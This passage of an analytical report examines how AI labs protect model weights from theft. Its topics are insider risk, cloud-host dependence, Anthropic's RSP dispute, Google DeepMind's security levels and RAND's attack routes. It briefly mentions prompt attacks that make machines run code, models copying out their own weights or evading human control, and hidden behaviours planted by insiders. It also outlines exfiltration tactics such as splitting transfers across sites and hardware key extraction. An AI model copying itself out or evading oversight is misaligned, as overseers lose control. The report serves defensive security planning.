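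Kanchwala (2026) sets out the allegations in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. The engineer joined OpenAI in July 2025 and was not authorized to enter the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans. He allegedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. Security staff later found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that the company saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

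If the allegations are true, the target was know-how and company plans, which no control on OpenAI's network would have protected, though a locked door might have. Ordinary office tools can also help a spy, as the alleged questions about rooms and calendars illustrate. One such question isn't suspicious, because new employees often ask where rooms are. A security team would have to notice the questions together with repeated visits to a room that the person had no reason to enter.

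### Whether a young lab is better or worse placed

A lab with 2,000 employees has far fewer people to watch than Google. At a company of 160,000, the alarm in the earlier example would flag about 1,600 honest people a month. A small lab's investigators can also know the teams well enough to distinguish work on a new project from theft.

Other features of a young lab make it harder to guard against insiders. If its staff doubles in a year, half of them have been there for less than a year, and nobody knows yet what behavior is normal for them. Researchers often have wide access because the lab gave it to everyone when it was small. They also make progress partly by discussing unfinished ideas with anyone interested. A small lab is probably in a better position than Google to protect its weights, because only a few people need to handle them, but in no better position to protect its know-how.

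A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its control, so labs have reason to worry about foreign staff being coerced. But the Ding case is a weak reason to keep Chinese nationals, or foreigners in general, away from sensitive work. One case is poor evidence about a whole nationality, and the judge found no proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. A ban would also do nothing about citizens with debts or grudges.

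Excluding foreign nationals would also leave labs short of staff. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and that labs may be unable to replace some of them. She considers US security clearances too slow for the industry and would prefer a new kind of screening, open to anyone who wants to work for the American side. A lab that treats one group as suspects may also lose its best source of warnings, because people whom a foreign official has approached or threatened have to trust the lab enough to report it. It is safer to apply the same rules to everyone with the same access and to promise help, including legal help, to anyone who comes forward.

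Ding's lawyers claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Judge Chhabria rejected the claim, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

Monitoring can also damage trust among the rest of the staff. Employees who feel watched may stop sharing ideas or be afraid to tell a regulator that their employer is cutting corners on safety. A lab can reduce this distrust, though probably not eliminate it, by telling staff exactly what it records, watching sensitive files more closely than private messages, and setting up a channel for safety complaints that the insider-risk team cannot read.

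Strict rules could also drive researchers to a competitor with fewer rules. This objection is weaker for weights than for know-how, because most researchers can work without the weight file if they have a good interface to the model, while nearly all need to talk to colleagues. A lab could therefore restrict the weights tightly, limit who knows the few techniques that would help a rival most, and let staff discuss the rest freely.

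## Relying on a cloud host's security

Some people who could access a lab's weights do not work for the lab. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud hosts, the companies that own the data centres. The hosts' staff repair the machines and manage the software that the lab's own programs run on.

A lab that trains its models on Google's machines gets Google's guards, server designs and Titan start-up checks as soon as the contract begins, without spending ten years developing them. But Google secures only the layers below the lab's own software, and the lab has to build the rest.

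| Layer | What the host supplies | What the lab still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Guards, cameras, entry records, destruction of old disks | Know which sites hold its weights, and ask for evidence that the controls work |
| Chips and servers | Purchase or design, repair, replacement | Decide which machines may load the weights |
| Start-up | Checks that a machine runs the software the host intended | Check its own software on top |
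| Isolation | Barriers between one customer's programs and another's | Separate its own research, serving and office systems |
| Accounts | A login system and a language for writing access rules | Decide who gets access, require security keys, remove people who leave |
| Code | Optional tools that block unsigned programs | Review and sign the code, and switch the tools on |
| Monitoring | Records of what each account did | Keep the records, read them and respond |

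The host enforces whatever rules the lab writes, including wrong ones. If an engineer opens a storage folder to the public by mistake, the host will send the weights to anyone who asks. The lab therefore has its own security work to do. As of October 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to audit its cloud settings regularly, have its security team review changes to its infrastructure, and plant fake model weights as a trap for intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

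A lab can therefore rent only the lower layers of production lockdown, one of the four parts of Google's rebuild. It still has to set up its own access rules, staff logins and insider controls. If an intruder took over a researcher's laptop, as in Aurora, the activity would look to the host like the lab using its own account.

### Where the models run

Anthropic has published more about this than OpenAI. Its February 2026 risk report lists its own service, the ordinary clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and two separate Amazon clouds, one for secret and one for top-secret material. Those two clouds ran a version of Claude for national security work. Its users needed security clearances, and Anthropic did not monitor how they used it.

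Anthropic has signed up more hosts since then. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the prospectus that the company published in October for its stock-market listing. Between May and October, Anthropic made deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* that it also signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra Holdings, a startup then seven months old. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush to unexpected demand for Claude's coding and office tools.

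These deals do not show which hosts hold the weights of Anthropic's strongest models. Some of the contracts may be for machines that are not yet running, or for work on smaller models.

OpenAI described research clusters on Microsoft's Azure in 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had also announced large deals with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. Its weights are probably in several companies' data centers, but outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of which models run where.

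### How several hosts multiply the risk

If a lab serves one model from five cloud hosts with ten sites each, it has at least 50 places to protect. It has many more copies of the weights than that, because each group of chips that answers customers needs its own copy. Each host has its own login system and its own language for access rules, so the lab has to write each rule five times and keep all five versions correct. Each host also has administrators and repair staff whom the lab did not hire and can't vet.

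Each additional site also gives an intruder another way to take the weights out. If each site limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, a 2-terabyte file takes 18.5 days to leave through one site, but only about nine hours if the intruder can send a different part through each of the 50 sites. No host would see the whole transfer if it were split this way.

An intruder would normally have to break into each cloud host separately. But according to Forlini, Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different hosts' chips. The software cuts costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. It may also give anyone who takes control of it a way into every host at once, so a lab should protect such a system as strictly as it protects the weights.

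The least secure host can account for most of the risk. As an illustration, if four hosts each had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year and a newcomer had a 10% chance, the lab's overall chance would be about 14%. Dropping the newcomer would reduce it to about 4%. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects weight security to get harder, partly because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity.

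A lab can reduce this risk by keeping its strongest models on the one or two hosts it trusts most. It would then have less computing power for those models, and customers who buy through the other hosts would have to wait or go without.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In late 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the company was probably breaking its own rules (*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, 2025). The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the version then in force (Anthropic, 2025), the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

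Habryka's argument has four premises:

1. Anthropic promised strong protection against a list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions where these companies offer Claude.
3. A senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by having someone alter the entry records or divert a new copy of Claude to a different machine.
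4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka added, less confidently, that Microsoft's data centres were known for weaker security than Google's or Amazon's, which might let in other attackers. He thought Anthropic had promised more security than it could realistically deliver, but he did not think its choice of hosts was especially reckless.

Two Anthropic employees replied, and their answers were not obviously consistent. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied its standard everywhere, including to cloud hosts, without exception. Holden Karnofsky said that theft by a host was outside the policy's scope. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. Karnofsky read "insiders"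 as including people at the hosts, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Clinton then told Habryka briefly that the May change answered his concerns.

Habryka objected that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic took "insiders" to mean the company's own people. He had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that on Karnofsky's reading it covered 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the hosts had authorized access to the weights. He later explained that he had been thinking only of people with such authorization, so Anthropic had also promised to stop host employees who could physically reach the machines but had no permission to access the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, although he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its hosts.

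After this clarification, the main disagreement shifted from what Anthropic had promised to whether a host's staff could take the weights. Habryka thought they probably could.

The two also disagreed about how likely a host was to try to steal from a partner, though both thought it unlikely. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams for this or that their executives would approve of it. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. If one tried, he expected a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Both views are personal guesses.

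Habryka suggested that Anthropic explicitly exempt the major hosts from its promise, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and stopped listing the specific controls that future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid. But in that month's risk report, Anthropic still said its security covered corporate espionage and still excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights".

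The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not appear to settle whether a host's staff are insiders. In the changelog, Anthropic justifies the 2025 exclusion partly by "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That fits Habryka's reading better, since a company would not normally call another company's staff its own employees.

In the same document, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 on RAND's scale once AI can automate the work of large research teams. It adds that developers bound by a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, but if the hosts joined one, the lab would rely on an agreement rather than a technical barrier to restrain them.

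Without an executive's order, a state that wanted the weights could still recruit a technician at a host, or pressure the host through the government of a country where the host has a data centre. Anthropic's policy would not have covered either case, however one reads "insider", because the company's promise did not extend to states that specifically target it.

### Encryption that keeps the host out

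A host's administrators are the easiest of its staff to keep away from the weights. Amazon designed Nitro, the system that runs its rented servers, so that no employee can log in to a machine and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. If the other hosts have similar controls, a rogue administrator acting alone will probably fail to steal the weights.

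A technician can attack the hardware directly, for instance by attaching a probe to the wiring. Confidential computing helps by encrypting a program's memory, but physical attacks can defeat current versions. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys that an Intel processor uses to prove it is running protected code, and cryptographic keys from software inside protected virtual machines on AMD's platform. They also showed how to use the Intel keys to undermine the same kind of proof for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such physical attacks.

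The cloud host itself, as a company, is the hardest party to keep away from the weights, because it installs the machines and writes the software that manages them. Managers who wanted the weights could order changes to the machines or software that no single employee could make unnoticed.

Support for confidential computing also varies between AI chips. Nvidia introduced it with the H100 and added encryption of the links between chips in the next generation, Blackwell. The links matter because a frontier model is too large for a single chip. But Anthropic also uses AMD's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Amazon and Google design their own chips, so even if one of these chips signs a statement of what code it is running, the lab has to trust the host that made the chip. A signature from an Nvidia chip is better evidence in a Google data centre because Google did not make the chip.

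Anthropic has published a paper on what data centres would need in order to keep weights secret from the people who run them. Habryka took this as a sign that the company's hosts did not yet meet those requirements. The inference is reasonable but unproven, because Anthropic has not said what protections it has negotiated with each host.

To settle whether it can rely on a cloud host's security, a lab would have to keep the key to its weights from the host. It would release the key only to a chip made by another company, running code the lab had signed, in a case that erases the chip's secrets if anyone opens it. The lab could then hire a team to try to break into one of these machines, with plenty of time alone with it. If the team failed, that would be much better evidence than a contract or an assurance from the host.

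Such a system would still cover only a minority of a lab's computing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of the rest paid for research, where code changes too often for confidential computing to be practical. Some of that research needs the strongest model's weights, and it also runs on rented machines.

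### Hosts that are also rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, compete with it, own part of it and buy its products. Anthropic calls the relationship "multifaceted and complex" in its prospectus. SpaceX is also a competitor because it owns the AI developer xAI (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers may put their own computing needs first, and may learn things about its business and its use of computing power that "could inform their competitive strategies" (prospectus, quoted in Forlini). They could learn this without the weights, because a host can see how many chips a customer is using and how much data moves between them. The host's AI researchers could probably work out when a large training run starts and roughly how big it is, even if the lab encrypts everything.

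Cloud hosts that have invested in Anthropic have a reason not to steal its weights, because the theft would damage their own stake. A host caught reading one customer's data could also lose its other customers. These incentives apply mainly to executives and do little to stop a technician bribed or threatened by a foreign intelligence service.

A lab may also struggle to demand better security from a host it badly needs. Anthropic describes the market for computing power as "intensely competitive", and a lab that is short of chips can't easily turn down a supplier that won't share its entry records or allow inspections. The lab has the most leverage before it signs the contract, so its security team should assess each host then.

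### When a lab builds its own data centres

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Around the end of September 2026, it began signing purchase commitments and leases for data centres that only it will use. The rent totals $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini reports that other companies will find the sites, supply the power and manage the buildings.

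In such a data centre, the lab doesn't need to be isolated from other customers, and its software doesn't run on top of a competitor's. It can choose the servers, control the start-up checks and write one set of access rules. Depending on the lease, it may also be able to install its own cameras and vet the people who enter. An isolated network for the weights would probably be easier to build here than in another company's cloud.

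The lab also takes on the work its hosts used to do. It has to make sure nobody tampers with servers on their way from the factory, keep the lowest layers of software up to date, and account for every disk. Anthropic has very little experience of this compared with Google, which has done it for a long time, so the first sites could easily be less secure than the Google data centres they take over from. Anthropic's partners will manage the buildings, so other companies' staff will still work near the machines.

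The copies of Anthropic's weights at other hosts will not disappear soon, because its existing contracts for computing power last between one and 20 years. Google and Amazon are also among its largest potential sources of finance for infrastructure, so it will continue to depend on them in some way. Until Anthropic removes its weights from a rented site, each new data centre of its own adds to the number of places to defend.

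## How Google DeepMind inherits Google's security

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, trains and serves them on Google's machines, so it does not have to trust a competitor with its weights. Its staff work inside the systems that Google rebuilt after Aurora. DeepMind is therefore a good test of how well those systems can protect weights, because it did not have to build copies of them first.

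### How DeepMind became part of Google

In January 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010. DeepMind's founders kept a good deal of independence and spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one.

DeepMind's technical ties to Google formed sooner. In 2016 DeepMind switched its research to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. That same year its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol while running on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, an in-house AI team, to form Google DeepMind. It moved the Gemini app team there in 2024.

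Brain's researchers had worked on Google's systems from the start, while DeepMind's came from a company with its own accounts, code and habits. DeepMind's use of Google's chips in 2016 doesn't prove that it followed Google's access rules by then. Mergers also tend to leave behind old storage folders or access groups that still include people who should have been removed, and one of these can be enough for someone to steal a copy of the weights.

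DeepMind still has its own head of security and privacy, John "Four" Flynn, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. But Google now treats the security of its models as a company-wide matter. A member of the research organisation GovAI notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the latest version of the company's main safety policy refers to "Google", where earlier versions referred to Google DeepMind.

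### What DeepMind gets from Google

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy on severe risks from its strongest models, Google writes that it protects those models using its "common security infrastructure". This includes the security keys, device checks, code checks and limits on direct access that Google developed for its other services.

Because Google designs the chips and servers itself, no outside host can tamper with them, though a bribed technician still could. Google's TPUs may slow a thief down a little, since someone with other chips would have to rewrite the software that runs the model. But the weights are only numbers, so a skilled team could make them work on other chips.

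Google's threat analysts track state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and have seen them use Gemini to research targets and write phishing messages. In 2022 Google also bought Mandiant, the firm it had called in during Aurora. DeepMind therefore has in-house access to investigators that a young lab would have to hire during a crisis. Google also has teams that monitor its products, services and infrastructure around the clock, although its monitoring missed Linwei Ding's copying for more than a year.

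Google built most of this to protect user data and keep its services running. The table sets out what weights need in addition.

| Area | What DeepMind gets from Google | What weights need in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access | Security keys, device checks, temporary permissions | A short list of the people and programs that may read the weights |
| Production | Code checks, start-up checks, administration through proxies | Controls for experiments whose code changes too fast for review |
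| Chips and buildings | Google's own chips, servers and guarded data centres | A record of every place that holds a copy |
| Threat intelligence | Research on state hackers and their methods | Knowledge of who wants the weights and how they would move terabytes |
| Incident response | Round-the-clock monitoring, experienced investigators | Alarms for large transfers, and someone on call who may cut the connection |

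In its 2026 framework, Google gives two examples of measures against weight theft. Google DeepMind mostly inherits the first, managing identities and access, from Google. The second, "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", is specific to AI. It means preventing people who use a model through an internal interface from working out or downloading its weights.

### The Secure AI Framework

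Google introduced its Secure AI Framework, or SAIF, in 2023 to explain how an organisation can extend its ordinary security to AI. It has six elements, here with an example of how each might apply to weights:

1. **Strong security foundations.** The weight store gets the same access controls and encryption as the company's most sensitive data.
2. **Detection and response.** The security team watches the machines that train and serve models, and knows what normal traffic from them looks like.
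3. **Automated defences.** Software cuts off a suspicious transfer without waiting for a person to read an alert.
4. **Consistent controls across platforms.** The same rules cover a model in a research cluster, in the Gemini app and in Google's cloud.
5. **Controls that adapt to new threats.** The company changes its defences after each test or attack.
6. **End-to-end risk assessment.** Someone follows the model from its training data to its customers and looks for weak points along the way.

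The fourth element probably matters most to DeepMind because Google uses Gemini in so many products. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and will look for the one with the loosest rules.

SAIF is too general to show how well Google guards its models. It doesn't specify which attackers a company should be able to stop, or how many people may read a weight file. Google offers other organisations a questionnaire based on SAIF, the SAIF Risk Self Assessment, which Google (2025) says produces a personalised report of their AI risks. A lab could use SAIF as a checklist of subjects, but it would still have to decide how strict to be on each. Google makes that decision for its own models in the Frontier Safety Framework.

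### The levels Google recommends

The Frontier Safety Framework is organised around critical capability levels, which are abilities that could make a model a severe danger if Google took no precautions. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, has five of them. Google recommends a security level from RAND's scale for each one.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
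| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as an OC3 group |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | Automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage, so the cost of more security to innovation is probably not justified |
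| Change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | SL2+ | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | The weights matter less because the speed-up comes from combining models with workflows |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | Theft could be catastrophic, which justifies substantial costs to innovation, but the whole field has to take part |

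"Security Level 2+" is Google's own addition to the scale. RAND's SL2 is enough to stop a capable hacker working alone. Google adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It gives these examples:

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs
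- test attacks that imitate well-resourced groups
- an active search for intruders, with incident response at all hours

Google says SL2+ "may include" these measures, so it has not promised any particular one. Insiders and well-resourced criminals are also the attackers in RAND's OC3 class, which SL3 is supposed to stop. Google's SL3 differs from its SL2+ by adding possible measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone, harden the infrastructure and stop data from leaving. These resemble two-party authorization and egress limits. At SL4, Google may also isolate the weights, strengthen its data centres and reduce the number of ways in.

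Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not the measures RAND lists. This is in line with the RAND researchers' advice, but makes it harder to check whether Google has reached a level. For example, Google could say it had reached SL4 without the hardware egress limit that RAND lists for that level.

The security levels apply while Google is developing a model as well as after release. Protection during development matters because a model may be most valuable to a thief in the months before anyone else can use it.

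### How good Google's reasons are

In its argument about biological and similar weapons, Google assumes that the people who steal the weights will also be the people who use them. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and then an attacker with few resources would not need to steal anything. Google warns that a leak could be highly damaging, and the measures it added against well-resourced criminals partly address this risk.

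Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with cyberattacks, but it recommends a security level that is not meant to stop them. It expects defenders to adapt after a theft. They would have to know about the theft first, and an intelligence service would try to keep it secret while using the model to find software flaws. Defenders with similar models might find the same flaws first, but many organisations are slow to install fixes.

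Google may soon have to apply this recommendation, if it does not already. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model passed Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, an early warning set somewhat below the critical level, but did not reach the critical level. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a newer model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities.

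Google's case for stopping at SL3 on AI research is stronger against criminal groups than against rival AI companies. A criminal group would get little research out of stolen weights without the tools and staff to use them, while a rival already has both and may need only a better model.

The SL3 threshold also applies only after Google has used a model to speed up AI progress well beyond the historical rate. By then the model may have been in use for months under weaker protection, unless the alert threshold gives enough warning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although the company was automating some parts of the work. Google therefore probably did not think Argon required SL3.

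Google doesn't recommend SL5, the level meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, for any of the five thresholds. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, without setting a security level for them. One covers models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google can't rule out their undermining human control. Google notes that its security measures also guard against a model copying out its own weights, but for models at this threshold it commits only to assessing whether their existing security is adequate.

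### When Google accepts a lower level

Google can go ahead without reaching the recommended security level if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. It can also go ahead if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google already publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models.

The comparison with other developers has some merit. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model, guarding Google's version more closely prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker if the other model is poorly guarded but nobody has stolen it yet. Suppose Google and another lab have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one model leaks is 19%. If Google cut its own chance to 1%, the total would fall to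 about 11%, even if the other lab did nothing.

If every lab used this rule, each could justify its security by pointing to the others, and none would have to improve. The rule is also hard to apply properly because labs keep most details of their security secret.

Google argues that its recommendations will be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopts them. This is a fair point about public safety, and Anthropic says much the same about SL4. But Google would benefit from better security even if its rivals did nothing, since stolen weights could help a competitor.

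### How the levels have changed

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, set capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and listed a range of possible precautions. The following February, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version, which added a recommended security level for each threshold.

The third version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, added the threshold for manipulation and recommended plain SL2 for all three kinds of misuse. Its SL2 measures were mostly things any careful company would do, such as securing employees' devices, controlling who enters buildings, fixing software flaws and storing models safely. SL3 and SL4 were much as they are now.

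Version 3.1 raised the three misuse thresholds to SL2+. It also extended the security goals to cover unauthorised changes to the weights as well as theft, such as an insider giving a model a hidden behaviour. Google drew little attention to either change. It added a short note on version 3.1 to its announcement of the previous version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The note covers only the new tracked levels and the fuller account of how the company manages risk.

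### Whether DeepMind starts ahead of other labs

DeepMind has had access to controls that other labs are still building. Google was already running its code checks, start-up checks and proxies on a huge scale when Anthropic was preparing its first set of ASL-3 controls. Because Google owns both DeepMind and its data centres, DeepMind doesn't need to negotiate with a host for entry records or inspections. A young lab's logins, servers and incident response are unlikely to be as good as Google's.

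This advantage is greatest for finished models that serve customers, because they resemble the production services that Google designed its strictest controls for. Those controls work poorly for research, so the copies of the weights that researchers use may be no safer at DeepMind than at a well-run competitor.

Google's size is also a disadvantage for security. The wide access to documents that Ding's lawyers described is a serious problem for protecting know-how, but a strict rule could let as few people and programs read the weights at Google as at a lab with 2,000 employees.

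The number of products is harder to deal with. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers would all get access to the model. If Google's products all send their requests to one shared service, each new product adds traffic but doesn't let any more people or systems read the weights. If a product team trains its own version or runs its own servers, it adds another copy to guard. Google also sells Google Distributed Cloud, which lets customers run some Gemini models on machines at their own sites, where Google doesn't control who enters the building.

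Heavy traffic also makes egress limits less useful. If Google's products sent out 10 terabytes of answers a day through one gateway, a limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let out a 2-terabyte weight file in under five hours. Lower limits at each of many sites would help only if Google also tracked the total across all sites.

Because DeepMind shares Google's infrastructure, an intruder who took over Google's central identity system might be able to reach DeepMind's weights. Google guards that system very closely, and a small lab's would probably be easier to break into, but DeepMind depends on decisions that Google makes for the whole company.

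### What outsiders can check

The public evidence doesn't settle how far ahead DeepMind is. Google says in its framework that it runs penetration tests on its security infrastructure, in which testers try to break in, but it gives no results. The mitigations chapter of Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has headings for training, safeguards during use, account enforcement, control of AI systems and trusted access, but none for weight security. Anthropic, by comparison, has published a list of its main controls for protecting weights and the attackers it does not claim to stop.

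The outside firm NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing one part of Google's AI infrastructure, a system called Private AI Compute that processes users' private data with Gemini in Google's cloud. Its ten consultants examined the overall design, the encrypted channels and the component that serves the model, among other things. The system is meant to keep users' data private, so the review is useful evidence of how carefully Google builds such services, but it does not establish whether someone could copy the weights. Google also reports that the Gemini app and Google Cloud are certified under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so certification is weak evidence that the company could prevent theft of the weights.

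Google's record of disclosure gives some reason for caution. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). In its review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, GovAI welcomes SL2+ as an improvement, especially against insiders. But it finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability, and does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

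Other developers have similar problems. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Google writes that its overall security "may commonly exceed" the levels it recommends. This is easy to believe of its production systems, where many sensitive actions already require a second person's approval, a measure RAND lists at SL3. There is no comparable evidence about the copies of the weights used in research. Even if Google met SL3 everywhere, it would fall short of what RAND considers necessary to defend against a standard operation by a foreign intelligence agency, which Aurora probably was.

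## Choosing what to build first

Google added its controls over more than a decade. A lab that wants comparable protection in a few years has to decide which ones to build first. It can list the ways someone might steal the weights, work out how well each control protects against each one, and start with the controls that stop the most.

### The routes to the weights

RAND (2024) lists 38 routes, in nine groups, that an attacker could use to get closer to a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. With help from the experts it interviewed, RAND estimated the chance that a single operation of each class would succeed by each route. Scores run from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives one example from each group.

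| Group | Routes | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the target has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misusing logins | 4 | Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding an extra, less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
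| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes a machine run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with outside code the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

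Nevo and colleagues assumed the target was an average technology company with SL1 security. They counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other routes to reach them. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing routes and attackers, and do not measure the chance that a lab loses its weights.

The number of routes with a score of 4 or 5 rises steeply with the attacker's class. An amateur has none. A lone professional has two, tricking staff and exploiting unpatched flaws. A criminal gang or an insider has 13, a standard state operation has 18, and a state's top-priority operation has 29.

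These scores date from 2024, and AI has probably made the weaker attackers more capable since then. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A lab that takes a week to install patches is much more exposed now than when RAND's experts gave their estimates.

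An attacker needs only one complete path to the weights. If an attacker has to get through two independent layers of defence, with a 30% chance at each, the chance of success is 9%. If the lab has also overlooked a second route with only one such layer, the chance of success by at least one route rises to 36%. For this reason, RAND warns that more spending against hackers does not make up for gaps in physical security or weak defences against spies.

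### RAND's urgent recommendations

RAND picked out eight measures that it wanted labs to treat as urgent:

- a security plan that covers all the ways someone could steal the weights
- all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems with controlled access
- fewer people with permission to read them
- interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it
- a programme against insider threats
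- several layers of defence, in case one fails
- outside testers who realistically imitate the expected attackers
- confidential computing, which RAND considered the hardest of the eight

RAND does not rank its eight measures. Only the insider programme corresponds directly to one of the four parts of Google's rebuild, although the measures on copies, permissions and interfaces have much in common with production lockdown. The list omits security keys and zero-trust access, but RAND includes them among the basic measures at its lower security levels.

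### Comparing controls with routes

A lab can make its own ranking in four steps:

1. Choose a handful of routes from different groups.
2. For each route and each control, suppose that the lab has built the control properly and that the attacker has got far enough to meet it.
3. Decide, for each class of attacker, whether the control blocks the route, slows it or does nothing. A control blocks a route if most attackers of that class would have to try another one. It slows a route if the attacker needs more time or runs a greater risk of being noticed.
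4. Give the control one point for each route it blocks and half a point for each route it slows.

The next table does this for eight routes and five controls, which are egress limits and the four parts of Google's rebuild. The second column gives RAND's score for the closest of its 38 routes. The entries under the controls are judgements inferred from how the controls work, not findings by RAND, Google or any lab. An entry for OC3 also covers weaker attackers.

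| Route | RAND's score for OC3 / OC4 / OC5 | Zero-trust access | Security keys | Production lockdown | Egress limits | Insider controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phished login | 5 / 5 / 5 | Blocks OC3, slows OC4–5 | Blocks all | Blocks OC3, slows OC4–5 | Slows all | Slows all |
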